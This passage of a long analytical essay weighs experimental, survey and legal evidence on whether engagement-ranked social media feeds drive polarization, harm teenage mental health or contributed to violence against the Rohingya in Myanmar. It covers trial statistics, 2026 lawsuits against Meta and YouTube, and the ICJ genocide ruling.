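| Average share of policy priorities that Republicans favour | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
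| Followed a conservative account (about half of participants) | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. X's ranker promoted conservative posts in this period and led some participants to follow conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so the activists' posts still appear after a user switches the ranker off. The researchers checked this and found that the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the ranked feed contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had never moved.

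If this is right, switching a long-standing user to a chronological feed does not bring back the feed they would have had without the ranker. This could also help explain the null result from Facebook in 2020. By contrast, people who leave a platform stop seeing the accounts they follow, and Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment.

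A feed's effect on someone's opinions may also outlast the feed. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) compares such experiments to taking the language app Duolingo away from long-time users for a week. The users would still speak the language, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing.

The evidence for lasting effects on X is indirect, however. No participant switched the ranker on and then off again, so the evidence comes from comparing people who had chosen different feeds before the study. The chronological users were older and better educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may also have differed in personality, such as how much they liked to control what they saw. The change in following was also probably too small to explain the whole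 pattern, unless it grows with longer use. After seven weeks, fewer than four extra people in a hundred followed a conservative account.

Costa ends *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* by wondering what could happen over several years. In the table, people who had used the ranked feed for seven weeks held much the same views as people who were already using it before the study began. Most of the effect may therefore come early and then level off, though this comparison isn't random either.

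The experiment matters here mainly because it shows that a ranker can change political opinions. A shift to the right is not a harm in itself, and many voters would welcome it. Ranking for engagement may not be the whole cause, since Gauthier and colleagues say that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, who was by then Elon Musk. But they also cite research showing that Twitter's ranker already favoured right-wing content well before Musk bought the company.

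### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

Even if an ordinary ranker polarizes people no more than a chronological feed does, a different ranker might make them less polarized. Stray and colleagues tested five alternatives on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. The experiment ran for up to six months around the 2024 presidential election. One ranker promoted posts and comments with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third added posts from credible news organisations. The last two replaced political posts, one with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats and the other with posts that challenged stereotypes of the two parties.

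Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD compared with the control group. The polarization index combined the thermometer with questions about having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points. The gap in the United States has grown by an average of 0.6 points a year over the past four decades, so this would undo about two and a half years of growth. People felt warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. The ranker that demoted insults and the one that added news reduced polarization by 0.042 and 0.044 SD. The other three had no significant effect on their own.

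Most other outcomes did not change significantly, including well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side and support for partisan violence. General trust in people did rise, by 1.7 points out of 100. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. They spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X, so a company using these rankers would lose little user time, and apparently none on X.

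The evidence for the fall in polarization is not very strong. The researchers had planned ten main outcomes. If these were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one crossed the 5% significance threshold even if the rankers had no effect. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, although Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed between the groups. Two findings support the result: the estimates for all five rankers were in the direction of less polarization, and the fall on the thermometer was close to the 2.1 points found in the ten-day experiment on X.

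The experiment shows what a better feed could do, but it doesn't establish the effect of ordinary feeds, because adding balanced news might make people less hostile even if their old feed had never made them more so. The experiment with the ranker that demoted insults is a closer test of whether the ordinary feed does harm. However, that ranker also promoted constructive posts, so its effect can't be attributed to demoting insults alone.

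Researchers at Northwestern University directly compared engagement ranking with a chronological feed on Bluesky. They built both feeds, along with a third that limited the influence of extreme users by demoting accounts that post unusually often. Engagement ranking tends to make these accounts so prominent that they seem typical. The researchers randomly assigned 2,000 people to one of the three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Compared with the chronological feed, engagement ranking increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it.

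People with the engagement feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other political side, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. This is better evidence of a distorted picture of society than of greater hostility, because people can believe their friends hate the other party without hating it themselves. They also thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it was, which is not the error critics would expect. William Brady, who led the study, suggests that they had seen so many people objecting to such posts that they assumed disapproval was widespread.

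After the election, people whose feed limited extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. The university's two accounts differ on how the first feed worked. According to Northwestern University, the design included making toxic posts less likely to appear, but Kellogg Insight quotes Brady as saying that the team made no top-down decisions about content. The difference would matter to a company that wanted a calmer feed but feared accusations of censorship.

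### Why small effects are hard to detect

Most of these effects are close to the limit of what an experiment can detect. The earlier figure of 17,400 people per group, for an effect of 0.03 SD, comes from an approximate formula for trials with two equal groups:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here *d* is the true effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because *d* is squared, a trial needs four times as many people to detect an effect half as large.

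Researchers can reduce these numbers by surveying people before the experiment as well as after it. Most of the variation in people's answers comes from lasting differences between them, which the first survey captures. If the correlation between someone's answers before and after is *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². The last column of the table assumes *r* = 0.8.

| True effect | People per group, without a first survey | People per group, with a first survey |
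|---|---|---|
| 0.12 SD | 1,090 | 390 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 6,300 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 56,500 |

The echo chamber experiment on Facebook benefited greatly from this. By the formula, a sample of 23,377 could reliably detect an effect of about 0.037 SD. Nyhan and colleagues, using information they had collected beforehand, could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 SD among their participants. Their conclusions about American Facebook users in general were less precise because the participants were not representative of that population.

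Anything that weakens the treatment makes its effect harder to detect. Stray and colleagues, for example, could not change participants' feeds on phones. If participants did half their scrolling on a phone, and the effect was proportional to how much of the feed had changed, the measured effect would be half the true one. The trial would need four times as many people to detect it.

Platforms could run far larger trials. Two groups of 157,000 would together make up about 0.14% of Facebook's 231 million monthly users in the United States in late 2020. Persuading that many people to answer questions about politics would be harder, and the questions are needed because clicks and viewing time don't measure how warmly someone feels towards the other party.

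### What trials on individuals leave out

Even a very large trial can miss the harm if it changes only the feeds of scattered individuals. Political hostility would be a shared harm, so a participant who gets a calmer feed still has the same angry friends. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that even a chronological feed contains posts that the user's friends found through the ranker and passed on. The treated group therefore resembles the untreated group more than people who had never been exposed to the ranker's effects would.

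Spillovers, the effects on people who did not receive the treatment, can be larger than the direct effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an American experiment in which a Facebook message let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had done so. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends.

A simple model shows how much spillovers could matter. Let *d* be the direct effect of a feed on one person's hostility. Suppose that each person's hostility also moves by *s* times the average movement among the people around them. If only one person gets the new feed, their hostility changes by *d*. If everyone gets it, the change *x* has to satisfy x = d + sx, so

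x = d / (1 − s)

With a direct effect of 0.03 SD and an *s* of 0.5, the effect on a whole society would be 0.06 SD. With an *s* of 0.8 it would be 0.15 SD, which few people would call negligible. But *s* could also be negative, if people respond to an angry neighbour by trying to calm them. With an *s* of −0.5, the effect on the society would be 0.02 SD. These values are invented, and nobody has measured *s* for political hostility.

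A small trial also leaves authors' behavior unchanged. Journalists, politicians and full-time creators write partly to rank well, because ranking determines how many people see their work. They have no reason to change their style when only a few thousand of many millions of readers get a different feed. If a platform demoted insults for everyone, insults would no longer bring authors a large audience, and they might write fewer of them. Stray and colleagues therefore expect their rankers to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them than in a small trial.

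That is plausible, but a change to every feed could also achieve less than a trial suggests. The keenest readers of hostile posts might move to a rival platform, and people who write posts might learn to provoke others in ways the software doesn't recognise. Neither a positive nor a null result in a trial therefore proves how much harm a feed does to society as a whole. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that experiments on individuals will usually understate the effects of social media, although they accept that overestimates are possible. Their reasoning is a good argument against treating the null results as final, but it isn't evidence of harm, because it would apply equally well to a harmless feed.

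Researchers could measure spillovers by changing the feeds of whole communities and comparing them with communities whose feeds were left unchanged. Companies have long tested their own products this way. This design needs a much larger sample than one that assigns people individually, because people in the same community resemble one another and each adds less information. If communities have *m* people each and a share *ρ* of the variation in hostility lies between communities, the sample must be 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large. With 1,000 people per community and only 1% of the variation between communities, detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes about 191,000 people per group instead of 17,400.

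### A minor cause or a small effect on everyone

Some researchers think the experiments confirm that feeds are a minor cause of political hostility. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) lists the belief that social media is a primary cause of polarization as one of three common misperceptions. The long-run trend supports this view. The gap on the thermometer has widened by about 24 points in four decades (0.6 points a year), and for most of that time hardly anyone had a social media feed. The 1.5-point change that Stray and colleagues achieved is a sixteenth of that rise.

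Others emphasise the number of people affected. A ranking change can reach every user at once and last as long as the company keeps it, whereas most other methods of reducing polarization are single encounters whose effects may soon fade. In the earlier threshold calculation, a fall of 0.027 SD would move about 142,000 people in every 100 million below the line. But a small change in how warmly people rate a party may have no consequences outside the survey. The number means little unless people above the line behave differently, and Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence.

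These readings are compatible, and Ceren Budak is an author of both the sceptical review and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Feeds could be a minor cause of polarization and still be one of the easiest to change. An engineer can change the weight a feed gives to replies much faster than anyone could redesign the American party system. That is a good reason for a platform to try a calmer ranker.

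The experiments on political hostility are a weak reason to classify feeds as dangerous. The case against tests based on local failure holds only if engagement rankers do serious harm and the ranking causes it. The experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and X both found no significant change in affective polarization. The reductions came from feeds that researchers had designed to lower it. A critic can reply that spillovers and years of earlier exposure may hide the damage, or that the effects may be worse outside the United States, where researchers have done far less of this work. These are possible, but the experiments have not measured such harm.

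## Evidence on the well-being of users, and the addiction trials

Most experiments on social media and well-being take away a whole platform or cut the time people spend on it, and very few change only the ranking. If people feel better after using a platform less, the reason could be less exposure to its ranking, but it could also be fewer notifications, fewer photographs of other people's holidays or an extra half hour of sleep.

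### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in early 2004 and reached other colleges in stages before it admitted the general public in 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) combined the dates Facebook reached each college with a long-running survey of student health. They compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. Facebook's arrival worsened an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, and more students reported that poor mental health had affected their academic work. Further evidence suggested that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with one another.

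News summaries convert this result into percentages that don't agree, so the index is safer to rely on. *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) gives a 9% increase in depression and 12% in generalised anxiety disorder, while *Facebook directly linked to decline in mental health, new study says* (The Times of Israel) gives 7% for depression and 20% for anxiety.

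Students didn't choose when their college would get Facebook, which makes this study much more informative than a survey comparing heavy and light users. Whole colleges also gained access at once, so the estimate includes effects that students had on one another. The main weakness is that selective colleges got Facebook first. If mental health was already changing differently at those colleges, that difference would be mistaken for an effect of Facebook.

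The study tests the arrival of a platform that didn't rank content. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that early Facebook had profiles and lists of friends but no feed of content. Ranking for engagement therefore didn't cause whatever harm the platform did. A modern feed may have made the comparisons worse, but this evidence can't show that.

### Paying people to leave

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, then paid a randomly chosen subset to do it. Those who deactivated spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and scored about 0.09 SD higher on an index of well-being. Many continued to use Facebook less afterwards. The payment users would accept for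 deactivating also fell by 14%, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media*, so some had apparently overestimated what the platform was worth to them.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger pair of experiments, run before the 2020 presidential election with about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,600 Instagram users. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks and the rest for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. In an exploratory analysis, the Instagram effect came mainly from women under 25.

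Both studies tested the effect of leaving the whole platform and found a small benefit. Participants knew that they had left, so some may have felt better because they expected to. Leaving Facebook may also help more than usual in the weeks before an election.

Meta ran an experiment called Project Mercury in 2020. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to court filings that became public in November 2025. Meta ended the project and says the study's method was flawed.

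Some newer studies restrict more than one platform. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks, but not calls, texts or computer use. Mental health, well-being and sustained attention improved, although many participants didn't keep the block on for the full two weeks. The trial tested the effect of constant internet access, of which social media is only a part. In *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, Calvert and colleagues (2025) report that symptoms of depression fell by about 25% among 295 young adults who cut back on social media for a week. Those participants had volunteered for the break and there was no randomised control group, so the figure is weak evidence of an effect.

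Not every review finds a benefit from giving up social media. Lemahieu and colleagues (2025) combined ten experiments with 4,674 participants in total and found no significant average effect on mood or life satisfaction. Many such experiments last only a week or two, and people who have just given up a habit may be restless before they feel better.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, the 2024 experiment with five alternative rankers, comes closest to testing the ranking itself. It found no significant effect on well-being, though its main aim was to reduce political hostility. A ranker built to protect sleep or body image might do better, but nobody has shown this in a large trial.

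### The dispute over adolescents

The large deactivation experiments recruited adults, but the public debate is mostly about teenagers, for whom researchers rely much more on surveys and national trends.

The American psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge think social media is a major cause of the rise in depression and self-harm among teenagers since the early 2010s. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), Haidt argues that smartphones replaced sleep, unsupervised play and time with friends, and that social media harmed girls most. The rise in depression and self-harm began as smartphones spread, appeared in several countries, and was sharper among girls, who use visual platforms more.

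Some of the decline in young people's mental health is well established. In New Mexico, major depressive episodes among young people more than doubled between 2013/2014 and 2022/2023, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Suicide deaths among adolescents were 31% higher in 2019–2023 than in 2009–2013. But the findings also describe a fairly steady rise in depressive episodes since 2009, apart from a sharper increase during the pandemic. A steady rise is consistent with the spread of smartphones, but also with anything else that grew over those years.

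In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed three surveys with a total of 355,358 adolescents. They ran thousands of defensible versions of the analysis, because a researcher who picks one version can often get the answer they expect. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

Twenge, Haidt and colleagues replied that this average combined television with social media and boys with girls. Haidt puts the correlation between social media use and poor mental health at roughly 0.15 to 0.20 for girls. By comparison, explaining 0.4% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. At that correlation, the expected difference in well-being between teenagers one standard deviation (SD) above average in use and those one SD below is about 0.13 SD. At a correlation of 0.2, the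 expected difference is 0.4 SD, which is large enough to worry about if social media caused it.

Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, doubts that it did. In a 2024 review of Haidt's book for *Nature*, she wrote that researchers looking for large effects had mostly found none, or small and mixed ones. Where they do find a link over time, the problems often come first, and the young people who have them then use social media more or differently. A National Academies report cited by the New Mexico court lists gun violence, poverty, social unrest and isolation among the other explanations proposed for the trend.

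Orben and colleagues' *Windows of Developmental Sensitivity to Social Media* (2022) falls between these positions. Among British adolescents, heavier use predicted slightly lower life satisfaction a year later at certain ages, around 11 to 13 for girls and 14 to 15 for boys. Lower life satisfaction also predicted heavier use a year later. The study could not rule out other causes, but the pattern is a good reason to study younger girls separately.

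Haidt's best reply to the experiments that found no effect is that they remove one person from social media and leave that person's friends on it. In a Danish trial by Schmidt-Persson and colleagues (2024), whole families reduced their recreational screen time to three hours a week or less for two weeks. Parents then reported fewer behavioural and emotional difficulties in their children, by about half a standard deviation. The effect was much larger than in the deactivation studies, but the trial included only 89 families, the parents knew what was being tested, and the limit applied to nearly all screens, not just social media.

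The present evidence makes it plausible that social media does modest average harm to some groups, particularly younger girls, but it falls well short of showing that social media caused most of the rise in teenage depression. Neither side's main evidence separates the effects of a ranked feed from those of a chronological one.

### Severe harm behind a small average

A platform can have a small average effect and still seriously harm a small share of its users. Suppose 1% of teenagers would develop an eating disorder in a given period without a platform, and 1.1% would with it. A trial with 10,000 teenagers in each group would find, on average, 100 cases in one group and 110 in the other, a gap that often occurs by chance. Researchers would need about 163,000 people per group to detect the difference reliably. Among 100 million users, the same difference would mean 100,000 additional cases.

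Critics sometimes treat this possibility as if it were a finding, but the same trial could equally miss 100,000 cases that the platform prevented.

Researchers have begun to study individuals separately. In *Social Media Use and Adolescents' Self-Esteem*, Valkenburg, Beyens and colleagues (2021) questioned 300 Dutch adolescents six times a day for three weeks. For 88% of them, social media use had little or no association with self-esteem in the following hours. The association was positive for 4% and negative for 8%. So some adolescents felt worse after using social media, even though the average association was near zero. The change was modest even for them, and a few hours of lower self-esteem are much less serious than an eating disorder.

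Individual cases provide stronger evidence of severe harm. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in 2017 after viewing large amounts of material about depression, self-harm and suicide. At the inquest in 2022, the coroner found that online content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way", and that algorithms had supplied some of it without her asking. This finding connects the harm to recommendation more directly than any of the experiments do, but a single case can't show how often teenagers who see similar posts come to harm.

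Internal documents in the New Mexico case describe another severe harm. According to a June 2019 document cited by the court, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers were teenagers. In October 2020, a Meta employee wrote that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of violating connections between adults and minors. These narrow recommender systems suggest accounts rather than rank feeds, and they did what their designers built them to do. Arturo Bejar, a former engineering director at the company, testified that the product was very good at connecting people with their interests, including an interest in little girls.

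An internal Meta presentation from August 2022 gives a much higher figure for a milder problem. It reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviours associated with problematic use. For 7.4%, this included use so late at night that it probably displaced sleep. Problematic use describes behaviour and doesn't establish an injury. A Meta safety executive drew a similar distinction before a Tennessee jury, saying she couldn't "rule out" addiction but saw evidence only of problematic use (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*).

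### The collective trap

Even if feeds make people worse off, they may keep using them because leaving while everyone else stays would be worse still. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) tested this explanation in an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*.

The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept their accounts. They then asked them to imagine that other participants at their university would be deactivating too. Finally, they asked whether students would prefer everyone, themselves included, to deactivate. Students had a reason to answer honestly because money could depend on their answers.

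| Average value for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needs to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount a user would pay for everyone to leave, including themselves | $28 | $10 |
| Amount a non-user would pay for everyone else to leave | $67 | $39 |

The first two rows are consistent, though they look contradictory. If a world without TikTok is worth zero, and the average user would pay $28 to reach it, then being on TikTok with everyone else is worth −$28. Leaving while everyone else stays is $59 worse, or −$87. Students therefore stay because leaving alone is worse, even though most would be happier if the app disappeared. The same calculation for Instagram gives −$10 for staying and −$57 for leaving alone.

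These results weaken the argument that people must benefit from a product because they keep using it. An economist who saw only the first row would conclude that TikTok was worth $59 to each user every four weeks. The results also support Haidt's reply to the null experiments.

The findings may not generalize beyond the sample of college students, whose social lives are unusually concentrated on one campus. Few people have experienced a month in which everyone around them gave up TikTok, so the students may have misjudged what it would be like. The experiment also measured the value of whole platforms, not of their recommender systems. Students could be just as trapped on an Instagram with a chronological feed, since the fear of missing out depends on where their friends are. A rule that applied to all students at once might remove the trap, but a better ranking algorithm would only make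 staying more valuable.

### One plaintiff in Los Angeles

Thousands of individuals, school districts and local governments are suing the social media companies in American courts. Judges select a few test cases to learn how juries respond. The first ended in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026). The jury also found that the companies had failed to warn of the dangers (ABC News, *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court over child mental*, 2026).

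Population studies can't prove a case like hers. Suppose Facebook increased the number of depressed students at a college from 100 to 109, in line with Todesco's 9%. Nine of the 109, about one in twelve, would have been well without it, but the statistics don't identify which nine. A civil plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. If statistics were her only evidence, she would have to show that the platform had more than doubled the risk. The one-in-twelve figure may understate the platform's role, because Facebook could also have made existing depression worse, but the study doesn't measure how often that happened.

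To prove causation, her lawyers therefore have to show that the product can cause this kind of injury and that it injured her. For the first, they rely on research and expert witnesses. For the second, they can use medical records, her account history and testimony from people who know her. California law requires only that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, so a plaintiff with a difficult childhood can still win if the jury thinks the app contributed substantially to her injury.

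The jury also had to find fault with the companies' conduct. A plaintiff harmed by an app must show that a reasonably careful company would have designed or operated it differently, or would have warned her. This requirement focuses the trial on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and on what employees knew about them. It also means that a verdict is weak evidence of how many other people have been hurt. A jury could be right that an app harmed one woman even if Orben and Przybylski are right about the average effect.

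In June 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict and denied the companies' requests for a new trial (Sunil, 2026, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*). Meta appealed in July, and YouTube followed within days (ABC News, 2026, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*).

No second jury has reached a verdict in the Los Angeles cases. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims. Another trial began in late October with two plaintiffs aged 16 and 18, who say they started using YouTube as early as age 3 and the other platforms at around 9. TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both, and Meta settled with one of them during jury selection. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused*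 (2026).

The first school district selected for trial also settled with all the companies. Its claim would have been a useful test, because the cost of counselling and disruption across thousands of pupils is closer to a diffuse harm than one student's depression is. A court would have had to decide how much of that cost came from social media, and because of the settlement, nobody knows how a jury would do that.

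### New Mexico and the states

New Mexico's case against Meta came closer to treating the harm as diffuse. The state sued under a consumer protection law, and on 24 March 2026, a day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury found 75,000 violations. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million. Jurors had to estimate how many people under 18 used the platform because they were not properly informed of its risks. The 75,000 violations therefore represent people Meta misled, and the state didn't have to prove that each of them was harmed.

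Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a second phase without a jury. In August he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as health or safety. He found the platforms "a significant contributing cause" of the state's teenage mental health crisis, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund to Abate*. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, including $420 million for treatment. Meta says it will appeal.

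PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the judge compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. The analogy handles the problem of multiple causes well, because a factory that adds substantially to dirty air is responsible for cleaning up even if other factories pollute too. *A view from DC*, published by IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, notes that under the ruling Meta's responsibility is not reduced by the fact that New Mexico's teenagers were already more vulnerable than most. But an inspector can measure a factory's emissions, whereas the court had to infer Meta's contribution from expert testimony, internal documents and official warnings. A "significant" contribution could still be a small fraction of the cases.

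The judge also ordered a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. The limit would apply to every minor in the state, so it could ease the collective trap in a way that one family's rule can't. PBS News reports that Meta has no deadline to introduce the limit.

Other states settled with Meta in August, ending a federal trial in its second week, before a jury could decide whether the company had harmed teenagers. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial over teen* (Ortutay, 2026) lists the terms, which include a daily time cap, no push notifications during school hours, and limits on "like" counts, but no change to what the ranker optimises. Tennessee's separate trial also ended in a settlement. The $25 billion penalty that a New Mexico judge imposed on Meta in October, sometimes mentioned with these cases, concerns privacy and hate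 speech.

### Design, content and free speech

The companies deny that they designed their platforms to addict young people. They also have two legal defences, which partly explain why the cases focus on scrolling and notifications. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, protects platforms from liability for publishing what other people post. The First Amendment protects editorial choices, and a platform can argue that choosing which posts to show is one of them.

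New Mexico therefore sued Meta over how it designed its products and avoided treating it as a publisher, as the state's Department of Justice explained to legislators. Design and content are hard to separate, because infinite scroll would keep very few teenagers awake if the posts were tedious. The feature does harm only in combination with what the ranker selects. Defenders of the companies can argue that the lawsuits are really about content, though plaintiffs can answer that the same videos would do less damage if the feed ended.

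Courts have been most reluctant to act against ranking algorithms. In a 2023 ruling in the federal cases, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed claims about features such as weak parental controls, but held that Section 230 barred a product-defect claim over algorithms that promote addictive engagement. The New Mexico judge declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms because of Section 230 and the First Amendment, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026). The verdicts and settlements are therefore better evidence about notifications, warnings and time limits than about ranking for engagement.

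The Supreme Court has not settled whether ranking for engagement counts as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. It expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave online. A ranker trained purely on clicks and viewing time would produce such a feed, though most large platforms also demote some posts under their own rules.

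## Myanmar and other cases of violence

The worst violence that critics attribute to a social media feed took place in Myanmar in 2017. The army killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the western state of Rakhine, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. By then Facebook dominated the country's internet, and both the army and Buddhist nationalists used it to spread hatred of Muslims. This is well documented, but there is much less evidence on whether Facebook's ranking algorithm contributed to the violence.

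### Facebook's arrival

Myanmar was under military rule for nearly five decades, and hardly anyone there was online when a political transition began in 2011. *Facebooking in Myanmar* (Kyaw, 2019) counts 500,000 internet users in that year and 21 million by January 2019, all of them active on Facebook. The number grew mainly because SIM cards became cheaper. In early 2014 a SIM card cost about $200, more than an average household spent in a month. The price fell to about $1.50 after two foreign phone companies entered the market, according to *The Role of Social Media in Fomenting Violence* (Rio, 2020).

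Smartphones came with the Facebook app installed, and shop assistants set up accounts for a small fee. People used Facebook to read the news, book bus tickets and make doctors' appointments. When the president resigned in March 2018, his office announced it first on its Facebook page. A witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that activists used Facebook to promote democracy and counter hate speech.

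Violence between Buddhists and Rohingya broke out in Myanmar's Rakhine State in 2012, after the alleged rape and murder of a Buddhist woman. The same year, Facebook began to receive warnings about abuse of its platform. In 2014 a rumour on Facebook set off deadly riots in Mandalay. The government tried and failed to contact the company, then blocked the site. Facebook staff first visited the country later that year. Starting in 2014, Myanmar organisations briefed the company at least five times at its headquarters in California and urged it to hire people who knew the country. Rio reports that Facebook hired no Myanmar staff until early 2019.

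Many of the warnings concerned Wirathu, a monk and a leader of Ma Ba Tha, a Buddhist nationalist organisation that reportedly had more than 100,000 members. He told an interviewer in 2016 that without the internet, not many people would have known his opinions. Early that year his account posted a six-minute re-enactment of the 2012 rape and murder, which people shared over 8,000 times before Facebook took it down. Lee (2019) recalls reporting another of Wirathu's anti-Muslim posts in 2016. Facebook took weeks to remove it, and did so only after many other complaints.

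### The attacks of 2017 and Facebook's admission

On 25 August 2017 the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, an armed group, attacked police and army posts. Myanmar's army responded with what it called clearance operations. Soldiers executed men and boys, raped women and girls, and burned villages. An earlier operation, from October 2016 to February 2017, had already driven out about 87,000 people.

In March 2018 the head of a UN fact-finding mission said that social media had played a "determining role". The mission's more careful full report, published that September, described Facebook as a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate, and the company's response as "slow and ineffective". The mission called for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech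 in Myanmar. It had not measured Facebook's effect, though people who quote "determining role" seldom mention this.

Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceded in April 2018 that the company had been too slow to respond. In August it removed many pages associated with the army, including the commander-in-chief's, as Ahlborn notes in *Hate speech in Myanmar (since early 2010s)*. Three months later Facebook published a human rights assessment it had commissioned, and acknowledged that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. The admission did not cover content that its ranker had promoted.

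### The judgment of November 2026

The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in November 2019 under the UN's Genocide Convention. On 19 November 2026 the judges ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine. The court had never before found that a state had committed genocide, according to *Myanmar guilty of genocide against Rohingya, says top UN court* (2026). The court rejected Myanmar's defence that the army had been fighting insurgents, CBS News reported in *Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya, U.N. top court rules* (2026). Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair (*Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026)).

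*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an unofficial guide to the judgment, reports that the judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 deaths and found that the operations had partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages. The six dissenting judges did not doubt that the army had committed serious human rights violations, but they thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could also reasonably explain its conduct, without an intent to destroy the Rohingya.

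Eight paragraphs of the International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) concern a "Facebook military network". Solomon (2026) describes the court's findings in *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?*, an opinion article in favor of holding Meta to account. The army ran or had links to 43 pages. It published over 10,000 pieces of hate speech on 36 of them between July and December 2017, calling the Rohingya animals and a threat to Buddhism. The judges treated the hate campaign as circumstantial evidence of genocidal intent. They wrote that the campaign, together with decades of discriminatory laws, "created an atmosphere that was conducive to the violence".

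The court voted fourteen to one to reject a further claim, that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited genocide. At a hearing in January 2026, The Gambia's lawyers had quoted a video posted on Facebook in August 2017, in which a soldier promised to clear the villages where "those animals" lived and told people to bring swords (Johnson, 2026, *Myanmar’s Rohingya People Called ‘Muslim Dogs’ Before Attacks, ICJ Hears*). The judges accepted that posts had encouraged violence and hatred, but were not satisfied that the posts directly called for genocide or that their authors specifically intended to destroy the Rohingya.

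Only states can be parties to a case at this court, so it had no jurisdiction over Meta and did not rule on the company's responsibility. The judgment is strong evidence of what the army published, but the judges did not need to decide how far the same posts would have spread in a chronological feed.

### The army's campaign

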